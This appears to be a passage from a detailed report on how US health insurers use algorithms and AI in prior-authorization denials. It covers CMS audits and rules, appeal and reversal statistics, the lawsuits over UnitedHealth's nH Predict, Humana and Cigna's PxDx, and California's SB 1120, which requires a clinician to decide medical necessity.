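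The finding closest to the memo's concern was about care planning. One company ran special needs plans, which serve members with particular illnesses or circumstances, and used a system that sorted members into categories by health status. The company relied on these categories, instead of each member's own assessment, to choose which conditions a care plan would cover. CMS objected that this left conditions out and took the choice away from the member. The memo forbids replacing individual information with a group label in this way when plans make coverage decisions. The report does not identify the system as AI, and none of the published findings mentions AI or a predictive algorithm, but CMS published only some of its findings.

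LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, drew a less favourable conclusion from the same report. It stressed that failures in the plans' internal processes still caused delays for members in 2024. LeadingAge represents nursing facilities, which lose income when a plan ends coverage early, but the audit findings support its point.

The report lists no fine for wrongly refusing medical care as unnecessary. CMS imposed 14 fines, totaling $2.9 million, in cases referred in 2024. Seven arose from the 2024 audits, concerned prescription drugs and came to about $435,000. The other seven were for charging members too much. Healthcare Dive (2025) calculated that total fines exceeded $3 million in the first four months of 2025, compared with less than $2 million in the previous four years combined.

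CMS carried out fewer audits in 2025 because of a bid protest, a formal challenge to the award of a government contract. Its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, published on 27 July 2026 according to the American Hospital Association, again describes coverage decisions that did not consider all the available information about the patient. CMS advises plans to give reviewers complete clinical documents, so that they do not refuse necessary care "based only on abbreviated summaries of medical records". The advice applies whether a clerk or a language model wrote the summary. A doctor who reads that the hip patient is "recovering well" can't tell that the summary left out her infection.

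The audits also found that contractors' decisions did not always follow Medicare's coverage requirements. A plan can pay another company to process requests, and that company may use its own software and reviewers, but the plan remains accountable for the results.

The 14 fines for 2025 totalled $1.54 million. Of the 18 violations behind them, 17 involved errors in charges and payments, and one involved drug claims that plans rejected because of mistakes about eligibility. For the second year running, CMS found reviewers missing relevant evidence but reported no fine for it. The way CMS calculates fines may partly explain this. The amount depends mostly on how many members a violation affected, and auditors can more easily count members overcharged through a billing error than members whose files a doctor read too quickly.

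### Proposals and rules since the memo

In November 2024 CMS tried to address AI in its binding rules. It proposed "guardrails" for the use of AI in Medicare Advantage from 2026, to protect access to health services, and clearer limits on plans' own coverage criteria (CMS, 2024). *CMS Rule for CY 2026 Highlights AI, Behavioral Health, Anti-Obesity Drug Coverage*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that CMS also wanted to turn some of its existing guidance into regulation.

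CMS published the final rule for 2026 after the Trump administration took office. It deferred the AI provisions to future rulemaking, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS tables GLP-1, AI prior auth policies in Medicare Advantage final rule*. Plans that used AI therefore remained subject to the general 2023 rules and the agency's explanation of them in the memo.

*CMS Releases CY27 MA, Part D Policy and Technical Changes Proposed Rule* (Gaynor, 2025) reports that the next annual proposal, in November 2025, concentrated on star ratings (quality scores that affect what plans earn), enrolment and the removal of health equity requirements. In June 2025, the administration had announced that it would not enforce a requirement that plans study how prior authorization affected members with certain social risk factors. Those studies might have shown whether refusals fell more heavily on poorer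 or disabled members. Without them, outsiders are less likely to detect the bias that CMS warned about in the memo.

Since January 2026, plans have also had to answer standard prior authorization requests within seven days instead of 14, and urgent ones within 72 hours. A plan that does not hire more reviewers will have to spend less time on each request or rely more on software. Plans must also publish what share of requests they approve, refuse, and approve after an appeal. CMS (2026) has since proposed a separate rule to make prior authorization for drugs faster and more transparent.

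The government itself has also begun to use AI for this purpose. In January 2026 it started a trial of AI and other technology in prior authorization for traditional Medicare, limited to selected services in six states. These services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds and nerve-stimulating implants, which CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse.

On 20 November 2026 CMS proposed its rules for 2028. The main financial change would cut payments to plans by more than $100 billion over ten years through the star ratings (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*). If CMS adopts the cut, plans could have a stronger motive to limit care, and the quality of their reviews would matter more.

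### What the appeal figures show

Medicare Advantage plans decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's analysis of data the plans report to CMS. They refused 4.1 million (7.7 per cent) in whole or in part. Members and doctors appealed about 470,000 of those refusals (11.5 per cent) and left some 3.6 million unchallenged. The plans wholly or partly reversed about 380,000 of the decisions they reconsidered (80.7 per cent).

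Such a high reversal rate suggests that many first reviews were poor, but KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents the plan needed. If the hip patient's doctor forgot to send the test results and supplied them on appeal, the first reviewer may have decided reasonably on the file she had, even though the patient waited longer for care.

The 80.7 per cent reversal rate also cannot be applied to all refusals, because people are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of the 4.1 million refusals that were mistaken could lie almost anywhere from about 9 per cent, if all the unchallenged refusals were right, to about 81 per cent, if they were mistaken as often as the challenged ones.

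An auditor can start by comparing companies. Centene refused 12.3 per cent of requests and reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, whereas Kaiser reversed 51 per cent of its own appealed refusals. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of requests and Elevance 4.2 per cent, but UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance three. A company that requires approval only for the most doubtful treatments may refuse a larger share of requests without being stricter.

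National refusal rates are also a poor test of whether the memo worked. Plans refused 7.4 per cent of requests in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 7.7 per cent in 2024, the first year of the new rules. The increase does not prove that plans ignored the rules, since the mix of services and requests may have changed.

The figures do not show how plans reached their refusals, including how often doctors overrode the software. Two plans could both report refusing 8 per cent of requests even if one plan's doctors rejected half of the refusals its software proposed and the other's approved them all.

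CMS is collecting more detailed data from some plans in 2026, broken down by plan and type of service, and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. Auditors could then see whether a company refuses an unusually large share of nursing facility stays, where predictions of length of stay matter most. Some members of Congress want to go further and penalise insurers whose refusals are overturned too often, which would not require the government to prove that any review was nominal. But plans decide the first appeal themselves, so a plan could lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals.

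## Patients' lawsuits over denials guided by algorithms

Patients in three American lawsuits allege that their insurers promised to have people decide on their care, then left the decisions to software. Two cases concern Medicare Advantage plans run by UnitedHealth and Humana, and the third concerns non-Medicare health plans that Cigna administers. In 2025 federal judges let part of each case go ahead.

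Those rulings mostly settle what patients can sue over. When an insurer asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judge generally assumes the patients' allegations are true and considers whether the law would then give the patients a remedy. No court has yet found that software rather than a person refused anyone's care.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the insurance business of UnitedHealth Group, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The insurance critic Wendell Potter summarises the complaint in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New.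 Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

The patients blame a program called nH Predict, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. In its 2024 memo, CMS told plans not to end coverage based on such a prediction alone.

According to the complaint, UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. The patients also allege that more than 90 per cent of appeals against refusals of coverage succeed. Potter points out that this figure covers only the refusals that patients challenged, though many commentators quote it as the program's error rate. The complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 per cent.

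UnitedHealth says the tool guides care. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, said the company does not use it to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company insists that its medical directors make those decisions, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports.

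Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director might sign every denial and still never depart from the number of days the algorithm predicted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly doubted whether Uber's risk team did more than approve automated decisions.

### Why a sentence in the policy mattered

The patients brought seven claims, all under state law. Under the Medicare Act, the federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans replace, or pre-empt, "any State law or regulation" about those plans, except on licensing and solvency. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that a state claim fails if it would regulate the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrate that standard's purpose.

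Five of the seven claims failed. Three relied on statutes in Oregon, Minnesota and California that require insurers to evaluate insurance claims promptly, individually and by reasonable standards, but Medicare regulations already cover how plans must decide them. A fourth accused UnitedHealth of bad faith, so the court would have had to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable. The fifth, for unjust enrichment, sought money that UnitedHealth had allegedly kept by not paying for care, but Medicare regulations also determine which care a plan must cover.

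The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because of UnitedHealth's wording. The company had told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care, and had not mentioned AI. The judge reasoned that a court only has to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it wrote to decide whether it kept that promise, without setting a standard for how Medicare plans should make decisions.

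Under the ruling, patients can't rely on state laws that require plans to consider the individual patient, because Medicare already requires much the same thing. They can enforce only a sentence that UnitedHealth chose to include in its policy. If the company deleted that sentence from next year's policy, new members would lose this claim, although CMS could still enforce the federal rule that a health professional must review refusals.

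The sentence also commits UnitedHealth to less than it might seem to. "Clinical services staff" could include nurses, therapists or doctors, and UnitedHealth did not explain what it means to "make" a decision. If a nurse copies the predicted discharge date into a notice, the company can say that its clinical staff made the decision, and the patients can answer that the nurse only passed on the program's decision. The judge has not yet had to choose between these readings.

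### Appeals that nobody finishes

People whose claims arise under the Medicare Act must normally complete Medicare's own appeals before going to court, a requirement called exhaustion. For care after a hospital stay, a patient appeals twice to an independent review organisation, then to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the patients in the Lokken case had completed all of these appeals.

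Judge Tunheim held that the patients were required to finish the appeals process before suing, but he waived the requirement. A patient in a nursing facility who loses coverage has to pay for care or go without it during the appeal, and the patients alleged that some people who went without got worse or died. They also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that came close to the final stage, which, if true, made it virtually impossible for anyone to finish the process.

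Sharon Merkley, one of the patients suing Humana, alleges that the company refused the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. When an insurer pays a claim late in the appeals process, the patient gets her money, but the appeal ends before a court can examine how the insurer made its decisions.

These waivers rest on allegations that the insurers can still dispute. UnitedHealth listed exhaustion among the 23 defences it filed in March 2025, so it may raise it again if the evidence shows that repeated refusals were rare.

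### Humana's vaguer promise

*Barrows v. Humana*, in federal court in Kentucky, concerns the same program, nH Predict, because naviHealth also worked for Humana. The patients allege that Humana disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the program's predictions, and that its staff would not give patients the program's reports about them.

In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued in August, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings held instead that most of the claims were not really about benefits. The patients said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment by medical professionals and had received an assessment by AI. They could prove this without proving that any refusal was wrong, so these claims did not have to go through Medicare's appeals. She waived that requirement for the one remaining claim.

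A federal judge allowed patients in a class action against Humana to proceed with claims for breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The patients conceded that Medicare law displaced three other claims. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) explains that the surviving claims were allowed because they largely concern whether the contract let Humana use AI to review insurance claims, rather than the resulting benefit decisions.

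The unjust enrichment claim survived in Kentucky but failed in Minnesota, and the way the patients' lawyers framed it helps explain why. In Kentucky they asked for premiums that Humana had charged for a service it did not provide, whereas in Minnesota they asked for the value of care that UnitedHealth had not paid for.

Humana's wording gives the patients a weaker argument. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) quotes the alleged promise as one to "work with" patients' doctors to help the patients get the most appropriate care, which does not clearly state who decides. An employee who phones the patient's doctor and then follows the program's prediction has arguably worked with the doctor.

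Humana also argued that CMS already polices misleading policy documents, so the courts should not intervene. The judge answered that, on the patients' allegations, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no patient would finish an appeal. That reasoning is not entirely convincing, since CMS can audit a plan without waiting for an appeal. But the 2024 and 2025 audit reports do not mention a predictive algorithm, so the patients have some reason to doubt that audits would be enough.

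### Cigna's promise of a medical director

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in California, concerns a promise in Cigna's plan documents that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The patients allege that a system called PxDx picked out treatments that did not match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then refused payment in batches without opening the files.

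ProPublica, citing documents, reported that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At that rate, the refusals took about 100 hours in total. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

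This case against Cigna falls under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, so Medicare's pre-emption rule does not apply. ERISA lets members sue an administrator that breaches its duty to follow the plan's terms. Cigna argued that it had followed the terms because its doctors were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. Courthouse News quotes him rejecting an interpretation of the plan "as allowing an algorithm to make the decision". Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* explains that he held this reading exceeded Cigna's discretion to interpret its plans. If the patients' allegations are true, having medical directors operate the system was not enough to keep Cigna's promise.

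Of the three cases, this one has come closest to a legal rule against nominal review. The holding is still narrow, because the judge was interpreting the wording of particular plans and other courts do not have to follow it. The judge also did not have to decide how much review would be enough, for example whether a medical director could spend just two minutes on each file that PxDx picked out.

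Three of the six patients could not rely on the holding because they could not show that PxDx had handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends a separate letter whenever it refuses a claim through PxDx, and that it had not sent one to these three patients. The patients alleged that Cigna often hides its use of the system but had no evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge therefore accepted Cigna's statement and dismissed their legal claims about the use of PxDx. The Uber drivers lost in 2021 for a similar reason.

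All six patients also lost their claims for the refused benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. The judge allowed them to try again.

Even a patient who receives a PxDx letter may not understand what it means. Randall Rentsch's letter indicated that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but he says he learned how Cigna used the system only from ProPublica's article. Cigna had denied his claim in February 2018, and he sued more than five years later, but his plan allowed only three years to claim benefits. The judge held that three years was not unreasonably short, although a court can extend such a limit for someone who pursued his rights diligently but was held back by extraordinary circumstances.

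### Getting at the insurer's records

Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. In the Lokken case, UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors when it ended nursing facility coverage for the patients named in the lawsuit. It planned to then ask the court to decide the case on that evidence. The court refused in September 2025, so the patients can also seek evidence about the thousands of other people they hope to represent.

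*Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued on 9 March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, requires UnitedHealth to produce much of what a court would need to tell a real review from a nominal one. This includes records from the company's internal AI Review Board and documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how much the company expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth.

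The most useful records may be those about staff. UnitedHealth must produce documents going back to November 2017 on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of medical directors and care coordinators. Care coordinators deal with patients and facilities and recommend how long care should last. The company must also produce its policies on nursing facility claims, going back to January 2017. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the patients can compare how it treated its staff before and after.

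The company must also give the names and contact details of the medical directors and care coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients. Unlike the Uber drivers, the patients can then have their lawyers ask those people how long they spent on a file and whether they ever went against a prediction.

The judge refused to order disclosure of nH Predict's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. This makes it harder for the patients to show that the program was inaccurate. The refusal matters less for the contract claims, because if UnitedHealth promised that its staff would make the decisions, letting software make them would break that promise however accurate the software was.

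Discovery has been slow. UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply, but the court gave it until 29 April because the records ran to tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). In May, when the case was about two and a half years old, the court allowed another short extension.

### Targets and refusal rates

Some evidence about the reviewers' practical authority is already public. Potter, citing reporting by the health news site STAT, says naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the days its algorithm projected, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. The court has not yet tested this account.

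Suppose a care coordinator has 20 patients with broken hips, and the program predicts a stay of 17 days for each, or 340 days in total. A target of staying within 1 per cent of that total gives her a margin of 3.4 days. If one patient develops an infection and needs ten more days, she will miss the target unless other patients leave early. If the target applied to each patient separately, the margin would be about four hours per patient.

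A coordinator in this position may have formal authority to recommend a longer stay, but she could lose her job for using it. The medical director who signs the refusal might not face that pressure, but might still see mostly cases in which a coordinator has already recommended ending coverage. UnitedHealth at first produced staff records only for medical directors. The patients objected that this left out the employees who deal with patients directly, and the judge ordered the company to include care coordinators. The contract claims do not depend on a law against such targets, because a strict enough target would be evidence that the staff did not really make the decisions.

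In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to the Minnesota court's order, the investigators confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The judge cited the staff's finding to explain why older documents were relevant, and did not rule on what caused the increase.

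The increase fits the patients' account, but it does not show that the software caused it. UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's services and its prediction tool at the same time, so either could have raised the rate. The pandemic also began within a year and may have changed which patients needed care. A higher rate does not by itself show that the additional refusals were wrong or that nobody reviewed them properly.

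In a declaration, naviHealth stated that it does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If refusals rose as much there as in facilities where naviHealth uses the program, something else probably caused the increase. But the judge accepted the declaration and ruled that UnitedHealth's policies for those facilities were irrelevant, so the patients may be unable to make this comparison properly.

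### What the missing review was worth

A patient who proves that nobody really reviewed her case still has to show what she lost as a result. Suppose a plan ends a woman's coverage on day 17 because of an algorithm's prediction, and she pays $6,000 for another 20 days in the nursing facility. If a careful doctor would also have ended her coverage on day 17, the missing review cost her nothing. To recover the $6,000, she would have to show that she still qualified for the care, which is what Medicare's appeals process decides. Judge Jennings held that patients whose claims depend on proving a benefits decision wrong must exhaust those appeals unless a court excuses them.

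The patients' lawyers have therefore also asked for part of the premiums back. They argue that members paid for a plan in which people make the decisions and received a cheaper service, so each member overpaid. In the Humana case, the proposed class for the contract claims includes members who never asked for care. The members don't have to prove that a particular refusal was wrong, but an expert has to estimate how much less they would have paid if they had known about the software. A member whose plan charged little or no premium may have little to recover.

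In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence against this theory. Under the filed-rate doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price a company has filed with its regulator. Plans submit bids to CMS, and the patients themselves say that the bids contain the calculations behind each premium. The patients replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came too late, and cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect a company that had not disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator.

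Judge Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but it may still fail. She also gave the patients until 14 October to submit expert evidence, which the court will use to decide whether they can sue on behalf of all affected members. A trial is therefore still some way off.

If the filed-rate defence succeeds, the patients will have to rely on losses from the refusals themselves, and Medicare law leaves most disputes about those losses to Medicare's own appeals process. The patients might then recover very little even if they proved from UnitedHealth's records that its doctors only signed off on what the program predicted.

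## California's law that a physician must decide medical necessity

The patients suing UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna rely mainly on promises in the companies' own documents, but California has made a similar promise a legal requirement. Senate Bill 1120 bars software from refusing care as medically unnecessary and leaves that decision to a licensed clinician. The state enacted it on 28 September 2024, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), and it has applied since 1 January 2025.

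A licensed health professional who is not a physician can also decide medical necessity, as long as she is competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the request, so a psychologist could decide whether a course of therapy is medically necessary.

The bill amended two almost identical sections of California law. Section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code covers managed care plans, which the state calls health care service plans. Section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code covers health insurers, which the state calls disability insurers.

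### What the bill added to the older rule

Before SB 1120, California law already allowed only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional to deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. The law barred any other "individual" from doing so, but a plan might have argued that this word did not cover a computer program. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) closed this gap by providing that a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity.

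The bill also requires the clinician to review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. This is the most important addition for detecting nominal review, because a doctor with the right licence now clearly breaks the law if she signs a refusal without looking at them.

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), three insurance trade associations opposed it unless legislators removed the requirement that a clinician give final approval to any decision involving AI. The committee's summary of the bill at that stage suggested that clinicians would have to supervise approvals as well as refusals.

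The final text is less demanding, and probably still allows a plan to let software approve a scan within seconds. It states that only a clinician can make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include an approval, but it refers back to the older rule, which covers only denials and modifications. Another provision lets ordinary plan staff approve requests, and the state's managed care regulator describes the requirement as applying to denials, delays and modifications.

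### What the software must take into account

California's law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that helps review medical necessity, so a company would gain little by arguing that its software isn't AI. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* reports that a Cigna spokesperson said the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI". The law would still cover a simple program that checks treatments against a list.

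The plan must make sure the tool bases its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the requesting doctor describes and other relevant information in the patient's record. The tool can't rely "solely on a group dataset". Suppose a program uses only a patient's age and diagnosis to predict her recovery time from the records of similar patients. The program would fail the first requirement if her doctor's notes contained relevant details it didn't use. The plan could still argue that the program meets the second requirement, because age and diagnosis are individual facts.

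The tool also must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking". The statute does not specify whether this protects the treating doctor's decisions or those of the plan's reviewer. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) includes determinations of medical necessity, which are the reviewer's job, among these decisions. On that reading, a plan could be in breach even if a clinician signs every refusal, because the software may in practice have made the decision for her.

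The tool also must not discriminate unlawfully or harm patients, "directly or indirectly". The plan must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and revise it to make it as accurate as possible. A plan could do this by counting how often clinicians reject the tool's recommendations, but the statute does not require it to.

State regulators can inspect the tool. Plans must also describe its use and oversight in written policies that anyone can request, so a patient can find out that her plan uses software without having to sue. But the plan does not have to tell her whether it used software in her own case. KFF Health News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have required companies to disclose their use of the technology to regulators, clinicians and patients who asked.

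### When software drafts the refusal

Suppose a man in a California managed care plan has back pain, and his doctor asks the plan to cover an MRI scan. The plan's software finds no record of physiotherapy and drafts a letter refusing the scan as medically unnecessary. A physician who works for the plan clicks "approve" on the letter, and it goes out.

The statute does not prohibit software from drafting the letter. If the physician read the doctor's recommendation, the man's history and the notes on his symptoms, and then agreed with the draft, the refusal can be lawful even if she did not change a word. If she read only the draft, the refusal is unlawful. The notes might have mentioned that the man was losing strength in one leg, which can justify an early scan.

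The refusal would also be unlawful if the system sent the letter automatically when the physician did not object within a day, because the software would then have denied the care. It would also be unlawful if the physician were an eye specialist who knew little about back problems. If the software did not use the man's medical record, the plan would have broken its duties regarding the software, even if the physician read the file carefully.

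The ban on software delaying care is harder to apply. If software immediately approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to physicians, who take three days to decide, it has in a sense delayed those 300. But if an ordinary wait for a physician counted as a delay, plans could hardly use software to sort requests. A more workable reading is that software can place a request in a physician's queue but can't put it on hold based on a prediction that the care is unnecessary.

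The plan must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if waiting longer could seriously endanger the patient. These deadlines give a plan that falls behind a legal reason to hurry its physicians, and neither section sets a minimum time for a review.

A regulator could compare a physician's caseload with the length of the files and argue that she could not have considered them. This argument would be easy to make at 1.2 seconds per case, which ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, but harder at two minutes, which may be enough for a simple request.

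The two sections also don't require the reviewer to be independent of the plan. Like the CMS rules, they let the plan set targets for agreeing with the software and penalise disagreement. A later California law protects clinicians who treat patients. From January 2027, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their "independent professional judgment" when AI informs care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law would protect the doctor who requested the MRI scan if she used AI when treating the patient, but it does not cover health plans, so the physician who refused the scan gets no similar protection.

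The plan must explain a refusal to the patient in writing and give the criteria it used and its clinical reasons. It must also give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the refusal. The man's doctor could phone the plan's physician and ask whether she had seen the note about his leg.

But software can write convincing clinical reasons too. The statute does not require the plan to record what the software recommended, which documents the physician opened or how long she spent on them. If the physician says she read everything, the regulator may have to rely on whatever the plan's computer system logged.

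Patients already receiving care have a further safeguard, which does not depend on the quality of the health plan's review. The plan can't discontinue the care until it has notified the treating doctor or other provider and that provider has agreed to a suitable care plan. To end a patient's stay in a nursing facility, for example, the plan would first have to agree with her doctor on what care she would receive next.

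### Which patients the law protects

SB 1120 applies to health plans that review medical necessity and are regulated by the Department of Managed Health Care, which says it protects the health care rights of more than 29.8 million Californians. The law also applies to health insurers under the Department of Insurance. It covers software used by medical groups and other contractors, so a plan can't avoid the law by delegating reviews to them.

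It is less certain whether SB 1120 covers managed care plans in Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The federal government pays part of Medi-Cal's cost, and the law applies to these plans only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals. The state did not yet have them in December 2024, according to a footnote in the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (2024). The department then writes that Medi-Cal plans "will be required" to demonstrate compliance until the approvals arrive. This seems to reverse the statute's condition, and the department may have left out "not".

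Federal rules give Medi-Cal patients some protection. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that these rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make a Medicaid managed care plan's decision to deny services, although they do not explicitly address AI.

The largest gap is self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays for its employees' care and often hires an insurer to handle claims. Most American workers with employer coverage are in these plans. ERISA, the federal law at issue in the Cigna lawsuit, generally exempts them from state insurance law, and KFF expects that ERISA would also pre-empt state laws on AI in claims review.

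Suppose two neighbours in Los Angeles both have Cigna cards, and software refuses them the same scan. SB 1120 protects the first because she works for a small company that bought a Cigna insurance policy. The second works for a large company that funds its own plan and pays Cigna to run it, so she has to rely on the terms of her plan and on federal law.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of health claims, but KFF notes that the US Department of Labor has not explained what this means when a plan uses AI. The department has taken action over similar conduct, accusing a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without considering whether each patient needed the care. The case settled without a court ruling on how much human review is enough. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients whose claims had been improperly denied, whereas a California fine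 would not compensate patients.

SB 1120 also does not protect members of Medicare Advantage plans, who depend on the CMS rules instead. Federal standards displace most state rules about those plans, as the patients suing UnitedHealth found. The Department of Managed Health Care's letter excludes Medicare Advantage from the new laws it describes unless it specifically indicates otherwise, and its entry on SB 1120 lists no exception.

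In a plan that SB 1120 covers, software can still refuse care on grounds other than medical necessity. If a policy excludes cosmetic surgery, for example, software could reject a request for an operation as not covered, without any clinician taking part. But the plan may need to consider the patient's medical condition to judge whether the operation would repair an injury or only improve her appearance. Under the law's words "in whole or in part," a refusal that rests partly on medical necessity needs a clinician.

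### Penalties, surveys and the 2025 guidance

Each of the two regulators can impose a penalty "for each failure" after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing, but the sections set no amount. If a physician signed 1,000 refusals without reading the files, the regulator could in principle count 1,000 failures. The penalties go into state funds, not to patients, and neither section expressly lets a patient sue.

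A wilful violation by a managed care plan is also a crime. A prosecutor would probably need evidence that the plan knew its clinicians were not really reviewing requests, such as an email from a manager telling them not to open the files. The Legislature's summary of the bill does not mention a similar crime for insurers.

The Department of Managed Health Care inspects plans periodically, and each time it must check their compliance with section 1367.01 and discuss it in its report. Plans must also assess their own compliance and correct any problems. The insurers' section requires neither the state check nor the self-assessment. A separate law, SB 1209, will allow fines of up to $20,000 per violation from January 2027 for insurers that do not fix problems found in state examinations (Alin, 2026, *California Insurance Law Holds Insurers Accountable for Exam Violations*). This may help if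 the law applies to health insurers.

In its December 2024 letter, the Department of Managed Health Care gave plans until 21 March 2025 to report whether they or their contractors used software to review medical necessity, and for what purpose. Plans also had to identify those contractors, affirm that they would follow each of the new rules and submit their updated policies. The answers help the department decide which plans and contractors to examine. But the department did not ask how many cases each clinician reviewed or how often clinicians disagreed with the software, so a plan whose clinicians reviewed cases only nominally could have supplied all the required information.

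The Department of Insurance issued its guidance for insurers on 5 May 2025. Much of it restates the statute, and the rest mainly explains how federal rules against discrimination in health care apply to software, including tools for prior authorization. Insurers that receive federal money, for example through subsidized policies, must keep checking their tools for discrimination and reduce the risk of it.

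The guidance does not explain how much review is enough, how long it should take or what records an insurer should keep, and it does not mention penalties. This may be because the department issued it under a provision of SB 1120 that allowed guidance on federal rules about AI, within a year of their adoption, without the usual procedure for making regulations. The federal government published its discrimination rules on 6 May 2024, and the department issued its guidance one day before the deadline. The department would probably need to use its ordinary power to make regulations to set a binding minimum standard for clinicians' reviews.

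### What the regulators have punished so far

California does not appear to have publicly enforced SB 1120's software rules as of early December 2026. In the closest case, the California Department of Managed Health Care announced a $500,000 fine against Cigna on 8 October 2025. The company had denied claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgment, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *12 payers recently fined by states*. Becker's describes this as a breach of the state's utilization review laws and does not mention AI.

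The fine shows that a California regulator is willing to punish a missing clinical review, and suggests that it may not need SB 1120 to do so. The older rule already allowed only clinicians to make these refusals, and a clinician who exercises no judgment has arguably not made the decision. The fine is weaker evidence of how the department would treat a physician who spent two minutes on each file and agreed with the software every time.

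Most of the department's other recent fines concern complaints, payments and delays. In January 2026 it fined Anthem Blue Cross $15 million, 30 times the Cigna fine, for longstanding failures in handling members' complaints. According to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *DMHC fines Anthem Blue Cross $15 million for longstanding & widespread failures* (2026), the plan must also work with an independent auditor for up to four years. The auditor could also examine how clinicians use software if the department ordered it.

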